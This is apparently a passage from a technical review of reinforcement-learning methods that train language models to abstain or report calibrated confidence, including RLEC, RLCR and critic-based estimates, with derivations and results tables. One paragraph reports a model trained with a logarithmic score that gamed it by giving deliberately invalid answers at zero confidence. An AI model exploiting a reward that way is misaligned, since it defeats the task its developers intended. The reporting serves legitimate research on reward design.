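If dividing by the standard deviation were the whole explanation, a run without that step should have succeeded. The Reinforced Hesitation run on MATH did not use it. Mohamadi and colleagues trained their puzzle models with Dr. GRPO, and the appendix to the Reinforced Hesitation paper lists the same software for the MATH experiments. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops both the division and a separate adjustment for the length of replies. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that this leaves the score's distance from the group average.

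In the MATH run, a wrong answer counted for far more at a penalty of 10 than at a penalty of 1, yet the model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points. The cancellation can't have caused this, though it remains a good explanation for Explicit Risk Thresholding.

Collapse to the average penalty fits the MATH run well, since the model behaved much like the one trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6. Leaving out the division may have encouraged this, because the largest penalties then influence learning most. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the gap between their scores is λ. If such groups were equally common at all five penalties, those at λ = 10 would supply 10/18, or 56%, of the total push towards abstaining, and those at λ = 0 would supply none. He et al. warn that high thresholds can dominate training this way, but nobody has tested whether that happened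 in the MATH run.

The failure can't be entirely due to large penalties dominating training. The run by He and colleagues with the original, undivided penalty had penalties up to 9, almost as high as in the MATH run, but its abstention rates still differed across thresholds. Several other differences between the two experiments could explain this. Half of the questions in the successful run sometimes lacked the evidence needed to answer them, so the model had more reason to abstain than on MATH problems, most of which it solved. The prompts in that run also stated the required confidence directly, while the MATH prompts gave only the penalty and left the model to work out the threshold.

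The successful run was also about four times as long, with roughly 590 steps compared with 150 and the same number of questions per step. The extra training could matter a great deal if networks first learn a simple policy that ignores the penalty. Even with the final version of He and colleagues' method, the abstention rate at t = 0.9 diverged from the rates at lower thresholds only around the middle of training, well after step 150. The MATH model was moving in the right direction when its run ended, so more training might have widened the 8-point range.

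## Training that keeps the threshold in the learning signal

He et al. call the method that worked RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets). It starts from Explicit Risk Thresholding, the method that had failed, but omits the division by the standard deviation so that the size of the penalty affects what the model learns. Because full-size penalties cause other problems, RLEC also shrinks the rewards at strict thresholds, and shrinks them more as training progresses. The researchers, from ByteDance and two universities, released the method and its code in October 2026.

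### One step of training

The prompt tells the model to work through the problem step by step, honestly assess its confidence, and give a final answer only if it is at least t confident that the answer is correct. Otherwise, the model should write "I am not sure." where the answer would go instead of guessing. The training program identifies abstentions by looking for that exact sentence.

As in the failed run, the program sets t to 0 for a tenth of the questions and draws it uniformly up to 0.9 for the rest. It rounds t to two decimal places, so the prompts include values such as 0.37 as well as round numbers. The prompts with t = 0 give the model practice at always answering, since abstaining there scores no higher than a mistake.

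In each step, the model writes eight responses to each of 256 questions, and all eight responses to a question have the same t in the prompt. The program scores them and calculates each advantage by subtracting the group's average score:

$$A_i=R_i-\bar R.$$

Larger advantages then have more influence on the update.

Suppose a group contains five right answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions. Five of the six attempts (83%) are right. If that share reflects q, the model should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. At t = 0.5, the wrong answer loses 1 point and the group's average score is 0.5, so each abstention has an advantage of −0.5. At t = 0.9, the wrong answer loses 9 points and the average falls to −0.5, so each abstention has an advantage of +0.5. Training therefore pushes the model toward the correct choice at both thresholds.

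### When strict thresholds dominate

The mistake in this group has an advantage of −1.5 at t = 0.5 and −8.5 at t = 0.9. The model uses the same weights at every threshold, so a strong push towards caution at t = 0.9 can also make it more cautious at t = 0.2. Thresholds between 0.8 and 0.9 appear in only a tenth of the prompts, but those prompts would account for 42% of the points lost if mistakes were equally common at all thresholds. The number of mistakes at these high thresholds also varies from step to step, which makes the updates erratic.

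A model under heavy penalties may also stop answering altogether. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* by treating the decision to answer as a switch. The model answers with probability σ(v), where v is a number that training adjusts and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A small change in v changes that probability in proportion to σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. So if answering everything loses points at first, training lowers v, and each further reduction makes the decision harder to change. The model can escape this state, but doing so may take exponentially long.

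RLEC did not collapse like this. The prompts with low thresholds may have prevented it, because answering them still earns reward on average even when the model is often wrong.

### Scaling the rewards without changing the rule

He and colleagues reduce the large penalties by multiplying every reward at a given threshold by (1 − t)^b, where b is a number they call the stability coefficient. The rewards become

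$$R=\begin{cases}(1-t)^b & \text{for a right answer,}\\ -t(1-t)^{b-1} & \text{for a wrong answer,}\\ 0 & \text{for an abstention.}\end{cases}$$

With b = 0 these are the original rewards, and with b = 1 no penalty exceeds 1 point.

The scaling leaves the decision rule unchanged. An answer with probability q of being right has an expected reward of

$$q(1-t)^b-(1-q)\,t(1-t)^{b-1}=(1-t)^{b-1}\bigl[q(1-t)-(1-q)t\bigr]=(1-t)^{b-1}(q-t).$$

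The factor (1 − t)^(b−1) is positive for every t below 1, so the sign still depends only on whether q is above t. The best policy is therefore the same for every b.

The table gives the rewards at two thresholds and the advantages in the group of eight described above.

| | t = 0.5, b = 0 | t = 0.9, b = 0 | t = 0.5, b = 1 | t = 0.9, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a right answer | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
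| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Reward for an abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of a right answer | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −1.5 | −8.5 | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| Advantage of an abstention | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.05 |

With b = 1, mistakes have a similar effect at both thresholds, and prompts with t between 0.8 and 0.9 would account for 21% of the points lost instead of 42%. But the push towards abstaining at t = 0.9 drops from 0.5 to 0.05. The proof shows only which policy earns the most, and a model may take a very long time to find that policy when other policies earn almost as much.

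### Raising b during training

The runs with fixed values of b showed this trade-off. With b = 0, the abstention rates at different thresholds separated early but erratically, and with b = 1 they hardly separated at all. With b = 0.5, they separated clearly only after about 400 of the roughly 590 steps, so a shorter run might have looked like a failure.

RLEC therefore raises b in a straight line from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last. A mistake at t = 0.9 loses 9 points at the start, 2.8 halfway through and 0.9 at the end. The model gets a strong signal while it is learning to distinguish thresholds, and steadier updates later.

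Under this schedule, the abstention rate at t = 0.9 separated from the others and stayed separate, even though the rewards ended up almost the same as in the failed run with b = 1. Rewards too weak to teach the model a distinction between thresholds from the start may therefore be enough to preserve one it has already learned.

### Results with two model sizes

He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. Base models have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The 30,000 training questions were the same as in the failed run. Half were mathematics problems, and the rest came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs.

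The researchers tested the models at ten thresholds, from 0 to 0.9, on eight benchmarks. Three contain mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024), two contain science questions (GPQA and part of MMLU-Pro), and three test knowledge (HotpotQA, SimpleQA-Verified and AA-Omniscience, which has difficult factual questions from many fields).

As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4B model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Given the same prompts, models trained with right-or-wrong rewards, with TruthRL's fixed penalty and with Explicit Risk Thresholding each behaved almost the same at every threshold.

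This is clear evidence that the 4B model used the number in the prompt, but the model did not fully follow it. When the prompt set a 90% confidence threshold, only about 81% of the model's answers were right. At the matching penalty of 9, those answers would lose more than 40 points per 100 questions, so abstaining on every question would score higher.

The higher thresholds are the useful test. The model got 57% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them, so it could have kept its accuracy above any threshold up to 0.5 without abstaining. Averaged over all ten thresholds, its accuracy fell short of t by 1.3 percentage points. Most of that shortfall came from the 9-point gap at t = 0.9, so the gaps at the other thresholds must have been small.

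The 30B model came much closer. Its average shortfall was only 0.1 points, so even at t = 0.9 its accuracy was at most about 1.5 points too low. But this figure pools the questions from all eight benchmarks, and the many correct answers on easier questions hide large shortfalls on hard factual ones.

Learning to abstain cost the models little of their ability to answer. The 4B model's forced accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training with right-or-wrong rewards. For the 30B model the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation did not do much harm either: ordinary training of the 4B model reached 58.5% with the division and 58.2% without it. (The tool-use experiment in *GDPO* suggests that this depends on the task.)

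According to He and colleagues, RLEC is the first method to successfully train a single model to follow explicit confidence targets. The claim is more convincing for reinforcement learning than for training in general, since Cheng and colleagues had already used relabelled examples to train one model to answer at ten levels of caution.

### More room to reason

Most of the experiments limited responses to about 4,000 tokens, which is short for competition mathematics. The researchers retrained the 30B model with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and its forced accuracy on AIME rose from 27.3% to 39.0%. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On MATH-500, for example, forced accuracy fell from 78.6% to 75.0%.

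On mathematics problems held out from training, the model with the longer reasoning limit abstained less at high thresholds, especially at t = 0.9, but still abstained more as t rose. A model that follows the rule should behave this way, because more reasoning raises its chance of being right, so more problems meet the threshold. If it had only learned to decline a fixed share of questions at each t, it would have abstained equally often under both limits.

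### How much the schedule adds

The researchers also tested the 4B versions trained with fixed values of b. The table pools the questions from all benchmarks, except in the AIME column. The shortfall is the average number of percentage points by which accuracy among answered questions fell below t. The score is the average over all questions and thresholds, with 1 − t points for a right answer and −t for a wrong one.

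| Training | Forced accuracy | Forced accuracy on AIME | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong rewards | 58.2% | 20.8% | 4.9 | 0.167 |
| b = 0 | 57.0% | 16.3% | 1.0 | 0.222 |
| b = 0.5 | 57.2% | 15.6% | 0.8 | 0.222 |
| b = 1 | 58.3% | 19.4% | 2.9 | 0.198 |
| b rising from 0 to 1 | 57.4% | 19.8% | 1.3 | 0.214 |

Both b = 0 and b = 0.5 produced better abstention than the schedule, with smaller shortfalls and higher scores. He and colleagues chose the schedule because it had the highest forced accuracy of the versions that responded to t, and they consider preserving the ability to answer a primary requirement.

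That advantage is less than half a percentage point on the pooled questions and about 4 points on AIME, or about one of its 30 problems, so a second run could change the order. Anyone who cares most about abstention could reasonably use b = 0.5 and train for long enough.

They also tried lowering the learning rate during training, which weakens the updates equally at all thresholds. This gave a forced accuracy of 56.7%, slightly lower than with the schedule. The result fits their view that strict thresholds in particular need weaker updates late in training, but the difference is again small.

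The abstention rates of the version with b = 1 on HotpotQA hardly differed between thresholds during training, yet its score was 0.031 higher than after ordinary training. The scheduled version gained 0.047. So about two-thirds of the scheduled version's improvement may come from general caution and the rest from adjusting to t.

### Independent evidence and limits

No other group appears to have repeated the RLEC experiment. In the closest independent test, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on TriviaQA. They also left out the division, and they used RLEC's rewards with b fixed at 1. They trained on each question with thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9.

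They trained a second model on the same prompts but calculated its rewards as if t were always 0.75. If rewards that varied with t had taught the first model to follow the threshold, its coverage should have fallen much more than the second model's as t rose. The table gives coverage on 200 test questions, averaged over three training runs for each trained model.

| Model | Coverage at t = 0.6 | Coverage at t = 0.9 |
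|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.0% | 75.5% |
| Rewards that change with t | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| Rewards fixed at 0.75 | 46.3% | 43.7% |

Training made both models much more cautious, but each model's coverage fell by only about 3 points between the two thresholds. This supports He and colleagues' finding that b = 1 gives too weak a signal. Terven and colleagues point to the same cause: when b = 1, groups without abstentions carry no information about t.

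The experiment doesn't test RLEC as a whole, because it had no schedule and its models produced about 12,000 responses during training, compared with 1.2 million for RLEC. The models also had to answer in at most 32 tokens without reasoning first.

The RLEC results have other limits. For lack of computing power, He and colleagues trained each model once, and they reduced the noise only by sampling several responses per test question. All the questions have short answers that a program or another model can check against a key. Longer answers, which can be partly right, would need different scoring. The models are small compared with the leading systems of late 2026.

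RLEC also used the same prompt wording in training and testing. Changing the wording undid the abstention that Moon had trained, and it is not known whether RLEC's behaviour would persist under such a change.

### Putting the number into the weights

RLEC gives the model its threshold as ordinary text. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with feeding a number directly into the model's weights. The number, α, controls how much training focuses on the model's worst responses. It is not a confidence threshold, and the paper's models do not learn to abstain. At α = 0.2, training tries to improve the average reward of the worst 20% of a model's possible responses to a prompt. At α = 1, it would try to improve the average of all of them. A lower α is therefore stricter, unlike a lower t, which is more lenient.

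They tried three ways of supplying α:

- **In the prompt.** A short text before the user's request states the value of α and explains it, for example as an instruction to make the worst 20% of possible responses safer.
- **In the output layer.** The model's final layer, which scores each possible next token, receives an adjustment that depends on α.
- **In the attention layers.** The same kind of adjustment applies to the layers that combine information from different parts of the text, so α can affect the processing before the model chooses a token.

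The two methods that change the weights work in the same way. Training creates five sets of small changes to the original weights W, which themselves stay fixed. A small separate network reads α and decides how much of each set to use:

$$W_\alpha=W+c\sum_{k=1}^{5}m_k(\alpha)\,\Delta W_k.$$

Here ΔW_k is one set of changes, m_k(α) is its share in the mixture and c is a constant. The five shares add up to 1. They shift gradually as α changes, so the model can also use values of α between those in training. For a model with 70 million parameters, the attention version had about 1% more parameters and took 8% longer to train than a model with a fixed α.

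Liu and colleagues trained their models at five values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, and compared the three methods on harmful replies, toxic text and film reviews. Both weight-based methods generally did better than the prompt, and the attention version did slightly better than the output version. The methods ranked in the same order with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The next table gives the 70-million-parameter model's safety scores on harmful replies, at values of α not used in its training. Higher scores mean safer replies.

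| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with α in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| Trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| One model with α in its attention layers | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| A separate model for each α | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |

A single model nearly matched the separately trained ones. But so did the model trained only at α = 0.1, and the differences between these three rows are smaller than the variation between training runs (about 0.2). On this task, a model could always be strict and lose almost nothing, so a good score is weak evidence that it used α. Abstention is a harder test of control, because a model that is always strict withholds many right answers when t is low.

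The weight-based method might still help with confidence thresholds, since it doesn't rely on the model to interpret a number in the text, but none of the abstention studies described so far tried it. It would be less convenient than RLEC, because users would need software to pass the threshold to the model separately instead of just writing t in the prompt.

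## Reporting a confidence and applying the threshold afterwards

A program can also apply the threshold, by withholding every answer whose stated confidence is below t, as in the RiskEval experiment. The model then doesn't need the threshold in its prompt, and training only has to make its stated confidence accurate. Wu and colleagues adopted this approach after their model did not respond to the thresholds in its prompts.

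### Averaging over every threshold

A suitable training reward follows from the threshold rewards. Let c be the stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With RLEC's rewards at b = 1, any answer earns y − t and an abstention earns 0. The program shows the answer at every threshold up to c and withholds it at every higher one. The response's average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is therefore

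$$\int_0^c (y-t)\,dt=cy-\frac{c^2}{2}.$$

He and colleagues show that doubling this gives

$$2cy-c^2=y-(c-y)^2.$$

(The two sides are equal because y² = y when y is 0 or 1.) The first term on the right is the usual point for a right answer. The second subtracts the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. Wu and colleagues derive the same reward from a scoring rule that gives 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. These are the scores in the *Nature* version of the hallucination paper, doubled and then lowered by one point.

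If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is

$$2cq-c^2=q^2-(c-q)^2,$$

which is highest when c equals q. The table works this out for q = 0.7.

| Stated confidence c | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |

If the model states 0.5, the program withholds the answer at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7, where it was worth giving. If the model states 0.9, the program shows the answer at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, where it should have withheld it. Each error loses 0.04 points.

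A model that states an accurate confidence q earns q² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the point for a right answer, only the Brier score would remain, and a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

### Giving some thresholds more weight

The average above treats all thresholds as equally important. Wu and colleagues also tried weighting each threshold in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which emphasizes thresholds close to 0 and 1. Because these weights grow without limit at both ends, they leave out thresholds below a small number ε and above 1 − ε. The average then becomes a logarithmic score:

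$$R=\frac{1}{L}\times\begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{c}{\varepsilon} & \text{for a right answer,}\\[2ex]\ln\dfrac{1-c}{1-\varepsilon} & \text{for a wrong answer,}\end{cases}\qquad L=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The expected logarithmic reward is also highest at c = q, but it penalizes errors near certainty more heavily than the Brier-type reward does. Under the Brier-type reward, stating 0.9 when q is 0.99 loses 0.008 points, a fifth of the loss for stating 0.5 when q is 0.7. Under the logarithmic reward, the first error loses almost as much as the second. The difference matters for users who set a high threshold, because the penalty rises steeply near t = 1.

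Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that adding a logarithmic score to the point for a right answer can make a deliberately wrong answer worth more than a real attempt. An answer with q = 0.2 and an accurate confidence has an expected reward of −0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. By the same calculation, any answer with q below about 0.65 is worth less than a deliberate mistake.

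They tested this with a small guessing game, in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time and got nothing right. The Brier version got 34% right. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version didn't collapse and was only slightly worse than the Brier version. (The formula that Wu and colleagues use avoids the problem, because its expected reward rises with q for any q above ε.)

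### RLCR

Damani and colleagues call their Brier-based method RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses what could be wrong with it, and then writes a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is y − (c − y)², plus a reward for using the right format. Like RLEC, RLCR leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation.

They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA questions, with none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer removed, and another copy on mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained models with rewards based only on whether the answer was right, and asked them for a confidence afterwards. They also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether those models' answers were right.

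The table reports two measures of confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. AUC, a measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Mathematics: accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
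|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong rewards | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| The same, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On mathematics, though, the classifier was clearly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. RLCR matched it there only after the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 solutions with analyses of their weak points, written by DeepSeek-R1.

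Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than from the written analysis. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis. When they asked the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards to write one, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps RLCR's reward and also uses confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

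Damani and colleagues also trained a model by giving it half a point for abstaining, which sets a threshold of 0.5. They then told it never to abstain and measured its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times RLCR's. This result supports the view that training at one threshold doesn't teach graded confidence, but it doesn't test abstention.

### A confidence from the critic

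The confidence can also come from a second network instead of the model's written response. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains this network, called the critic, alongside the language model. The critic reads a response and predicts the reward it will earn, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. When a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is q. Wu and colleagues therefore used the critic's estimate at the last token of the response as the confidence.

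This requires no change to the reward or the prompt, but it does require keeping the critic and running it with the model. The critic is also less useful for locating an error within a solution, because its estimate fell when the model identified a contradiction, not at the earlier step that caused it.

### Results on BeyondAIME

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with each of these methods. They tested the trained models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in the AIME competition. For comparison, they asked larger models to state a confidence, without training them further.

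For their main measure of hallucination, they average the rates of right and wrong answers over all thresholds, divide the first average by the second, divide the result by the same ratio at t = 0, and take the logarithm. An answer with confidence c passes a fraction c of all thresholds, so the measure equals the logarithm of the ratio of average confidence in right answers to average confidence in wrong ones. The last column of the table gives this ratio, without the logarithm. Calibration error here is a smoothed version that doesn't depend on how the answers are grouped.

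| Model | Forced accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Confidence in right answers ÷ in wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, right-or-wrong rewards | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | 1.1 |
| 4B, Brier-type reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 2.2 |
| 4B, logarithmic reward | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 | 3.0 |
| 4B, critic's estimate | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 3.3 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.164 | 0.738 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 1.2 |

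All three methods made the small model much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and none made it less accurate than ordinary training did. The ratio alone is a poor measure of usefulness, because halving every stated confidence would leave the ratio unchanged but make the program withhold far more answers.

A more practical measure is how often the model makes the correct choice at t = 0.5, either giving a right answer or withholding a wrong one. The Brier-trained model chose correctly on 78% of the problems, while always abstaining would have been correct on about 60%. GPT-5 chose correctly on 72%, only four points more than if it had always answered. The comparison favors the small model in one respect, because it was trained to state its confidence on mathematics problems, while GPT-5 was only prompted to do so.

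The ranking of the three methods is less certain. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the Brier-trained model had the highest AUC and the logarithmic one had the highest ratio, so the critic's lead on BeyondAIME may not hold on other tests.

The researchers also trained models to attach a confidence to each step of a solution, so that a program could highlight doubtful steps instead of hiding the whole answer. They had no labels for individual steps, so they combined the steps' confidences into one number and rewarded it based on whether the final answer was correct. If the confidences are multiplied, ten steps at 80% each give a plausible 11% for a wrong solution, even though every step is overconfident. Taking the lowest confidence instead pushes the model to single out the weakest step. With GPT-5 judging the steps, the step-level AUC was 0.79 with the lowest confidence, 0.74 with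 multiplication and 0.62 before training.

### Against fixed-penalty models on MATH

If the stated confidence c equals q, applying the threshold afterwards gives the same decisions as the best policy trained directly on the penalty. To test how close the two come in practice, Mohamadi and colleagues trained one RLCR model on MATH and withheld its answers whenever c was below λ/(1 + λ). They compared it with their five fixed-penalty models, each at the penalty it was trained with. The last column gives the fixed-penalty model's lead in points per 100 problems.

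| Penalty λ | Threshold | RLCR: right | Wrong | Fixed-penalty model: right | Wrong | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.7% | 11.3% | 88.5% | 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.3% | 7.4% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 42.7% | 2.6% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 18.6 |

RLCR and the fixed-penalty models score about the same when mistakes carry no penalty, but the fixed-penalty models lead by 18.6 points at λ = 10. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that RLCR has to learn a harder, more general task, since it must report an accurate confidence for every answer.

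Part of the gap may also have a simpler cause. RLCR's results are almost identical at thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83, so it stated hardly any confidences in between. When the threshold rose from 0.83 to 0.91, the program withheld another 38 right answers and 3 wrong ones per 100 problems. Many of these answers probably had a stated confidence of 0.9, just below the unrounded threshold of 0.909. About 92% of the newly withheld answers were right, so they were worth giving even at λ = 10.

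Keeping them would have raised RLCR's score from about 17 points to 23, but the fixed-penalty model scored 35, so an unlucky cut-off explains only about a third of the gap. The fixed-penalty model was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones at this end of the scale. It answered about 66% of the problems and got 96% of its answers right, while RLCR answered 45% and got 94% right.

The comparison is between five training runs and one. It supports training directly for a penalty that the developer knows in advance. It doesn't show that a single model given the penalty in its prompt would beat RLCR. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on all five penalties, and it responded only weakly to them.

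### Against RLEC

He and colleagues compared RLCR with RLEC, a single model that does adjust to the stated threshold. They used the same training questions, ten test thresholds, shortfall, and score as in their other experiments.

| Model | Method | Forced accuracy | Shortfall below t, in points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | RLCR | 57.4% | 9.0 | 0.235 |
| 4B | RLEC | 57.4% | 1.3 | 0.214 |
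| 30B | RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 | 0.236 |
| 30B | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 | 0.261 |

At 4B, RLEC had a much smaller shortfall but a lower score. At 30B, it did better on both measures.

The 4B shortfall is probably misleading. He and colleagues count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing at a threshold. If that happens only at t = 0.9, the shortfall there is 90 points, and the average over ten thresholds is exactly 9. RLCR's shortfall was 9.0 points both on the pooled questions and on GSM8K, where it could answer 93% of the problems correctly. This is probably because the 4B RLCR model almost never stated a confidence of 0.9 or more.

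In that case, RLCR was too cautious at t = 0.9 but met the target at every other threshold, while RLEC gave too many wrong answers at t = 0.9. RLCR has the better score at this size, and the score doesn't depend on this convention.

At 30B, RLEC led overall but scored higher than RLCR on only four of the eight benchmarks. RLCR scored higher on the other four, including GPQA and AIME. Most of RLEC's advantage came from difficult factual questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, for example, RLEC scored −0.13, while RLCR scored −0.31, no better than ordinary training with right-or-wrong rewards. The 4B RLCR model was less overconfident on these questions. Each model was trained only once, so it is hard to tell whether size caused the reversal.

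He and colleagues also compared the 30B models' error rates at equal coverage. RLEC had a slightly lower error rate on the pooled questions, but RLCR did when every benchmark counted equally. The two methods therefore seem about equally good at ranking answers from safe to risky. They differ more in how many answers they give at a stated t, and RLEC could reach lower coverage than RLCR.

### Confidence in steps of a tenth

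The prompt for RLCR allowed any number between 0 and 1, but every confidence He and colleagues observed was a multiple of 0.1. A threshold applied afterwards can't separate two answers with the same stated confidence of 0.9, so any threshold above 0.8 and up to 0.9 has the same effect. A threshold of 0.91 withholds every answer except those with a stated confidence of 1. RLEC's abstention rate, by contrast, changed gradually as He and colleagues raised t in steps of 0.01.

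This made no difference to their main comparison, which used only thresholds in tenths, but it limits control over RLCR where strict users need it most. Averaging several confidences for the same answer may help, since the average can fall between tenths, but it requires generating more text. Damani and colleagues had their model write several analyses of the same answer and averaged the resulting confidences, which improved calibration slightly. A critic's estimate varies continuously, so it isn't restricted to tenths.

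### Choosing between the two routes

Applying the threshold outside the model makes abstention easy to inspect. An operator can record each answer's confidence, see why the program withheld it, and change t without retraining the model or asking the question again. Raising t can never cause the program to show an answer it had withheld. The operator can test the model on questions with known answers and correct the cut-off if the stated confidences are too high. Damani and colleagues also used stated confidences to get more accurate results, by sampling several answers and giving the more confident ones more weight in a vote.

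The rule guarantees only that the stated confidence is at least t. The answers may still be right less often than t, as RLCR's results on factual questions show. RLEC does not guarantee even this, because no external check confirms that the model followed the prompt.

Direct training has the advantage that the threshold can affect the whole response. When mistakes carry a high penalty, the model could check its work more carefully, or give up early on a problem it is unlikely to solve. RLCR produces its answer before anyone applies a threshold, so it does the same work for a casual user as for a hospital. The fixed-penalty model's higher coverage and accuracy at λ = 10 are consistent with this advantage, although better confidence estimates could have produced the same result.

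For a company that runs its own software around a model, RLCR with a tested cut-off is a reasonable default, since there is little evidence that RLEC is better and a cut-off applied outside the model is easier to correct. Someone using an ordinary chat window has no software to withhold answers, so they would need a model that follows the threshold in the prompt.

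## Behaviour on thresholds and subjects not seen in training

A user may state a threshold that was not used in training, either between the training values or outside their range. The user may also ask about a new subject, phrase the threshold differently or set a different kind of task. A model can follow the threshold correctly under one of these changes but not under another.

### Between the trained thresholds

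He et al. tested how finely a user can adjust a model trained with RLEC. They raised the confidence threshold t in steps of 0.01 and, at each step, sampled 1,024 responses to each of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The abstention rate rose steadily, starting from thresholds as low as 0.01 and 0.02, and accuracy among answered questions generally met or exceeded t. At low thresholds, raising t removed many wrong answers but hardly changed the share of responses that were right.

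The curves had small reversals between neighbouring thresholds, which the researchers attributed to sampling noise. With more than 61,000 responses per threshold, noise can move the abstention rate by only a few tenths of a percentage point. Any larger reversal would mean the model treats neighbouring thresholds slightly inconsistently.

This is good evidence of fine control, but the thresholds up to 0.90 weren't new. Training also used two-decimal thresholds, so each of these had appeared with roughly 300 or more training questions.

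In Moon's experiment with relabelled examples, OLMo 3 7B was trained with the scoring rule stated at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9. It then answered 31% of the test questions at 0.5, 4% at 0.6, 1% at 0.75 and almost none at 0.9. The model correctly answered less often as the threshold rose, but between the two trained values it behaved almost as if t were 0.9. It withheld about 94% of the right answers whose estimated chance of being correct was above 0.75, and at t = 0.75 it scored no better than a model that always abstains. The labels may be the cause, since only 3% of the training questions had an answer as their target at t = 0.9, and the model could have learned never to answer at that setting.

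Training at four thresholds (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) worked better. At each of four unseen values, the model's coverage was between its coverage at the neighbouring values. It beat constant abstention at 0.4 and 0.6, but again not at 0.75. This version also had 50% more training examples, so the extra thresholds may not account for all of the improvement.

The choice of model matters too. In Moon's single training run of Qwen2.5-7B, which used only thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model averaged 0.088 points per question at the unseen threshold of 0.75, up from -0.054 before training.

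Terven and colleagues also tested their models at 0.65 and 0.85, which lie between the thresholds used in training. Coverage on 2,000 TriviaQA questions fell by 2.0 percentage points between these two thresholds, and by 2.2 points in the control model whose rewards ignored the threshold. Their model barely responded to the trained thresholds either, so the result is little evidence about the values in between.

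### Outside the trained range

He and colleagues also ran the AIME test at thresholds up to t = 0.95, above the training maximum of 0.90. The abstention rate, the accuracy and the shares of right and wrong answers all continued their earlier trends smoothly.

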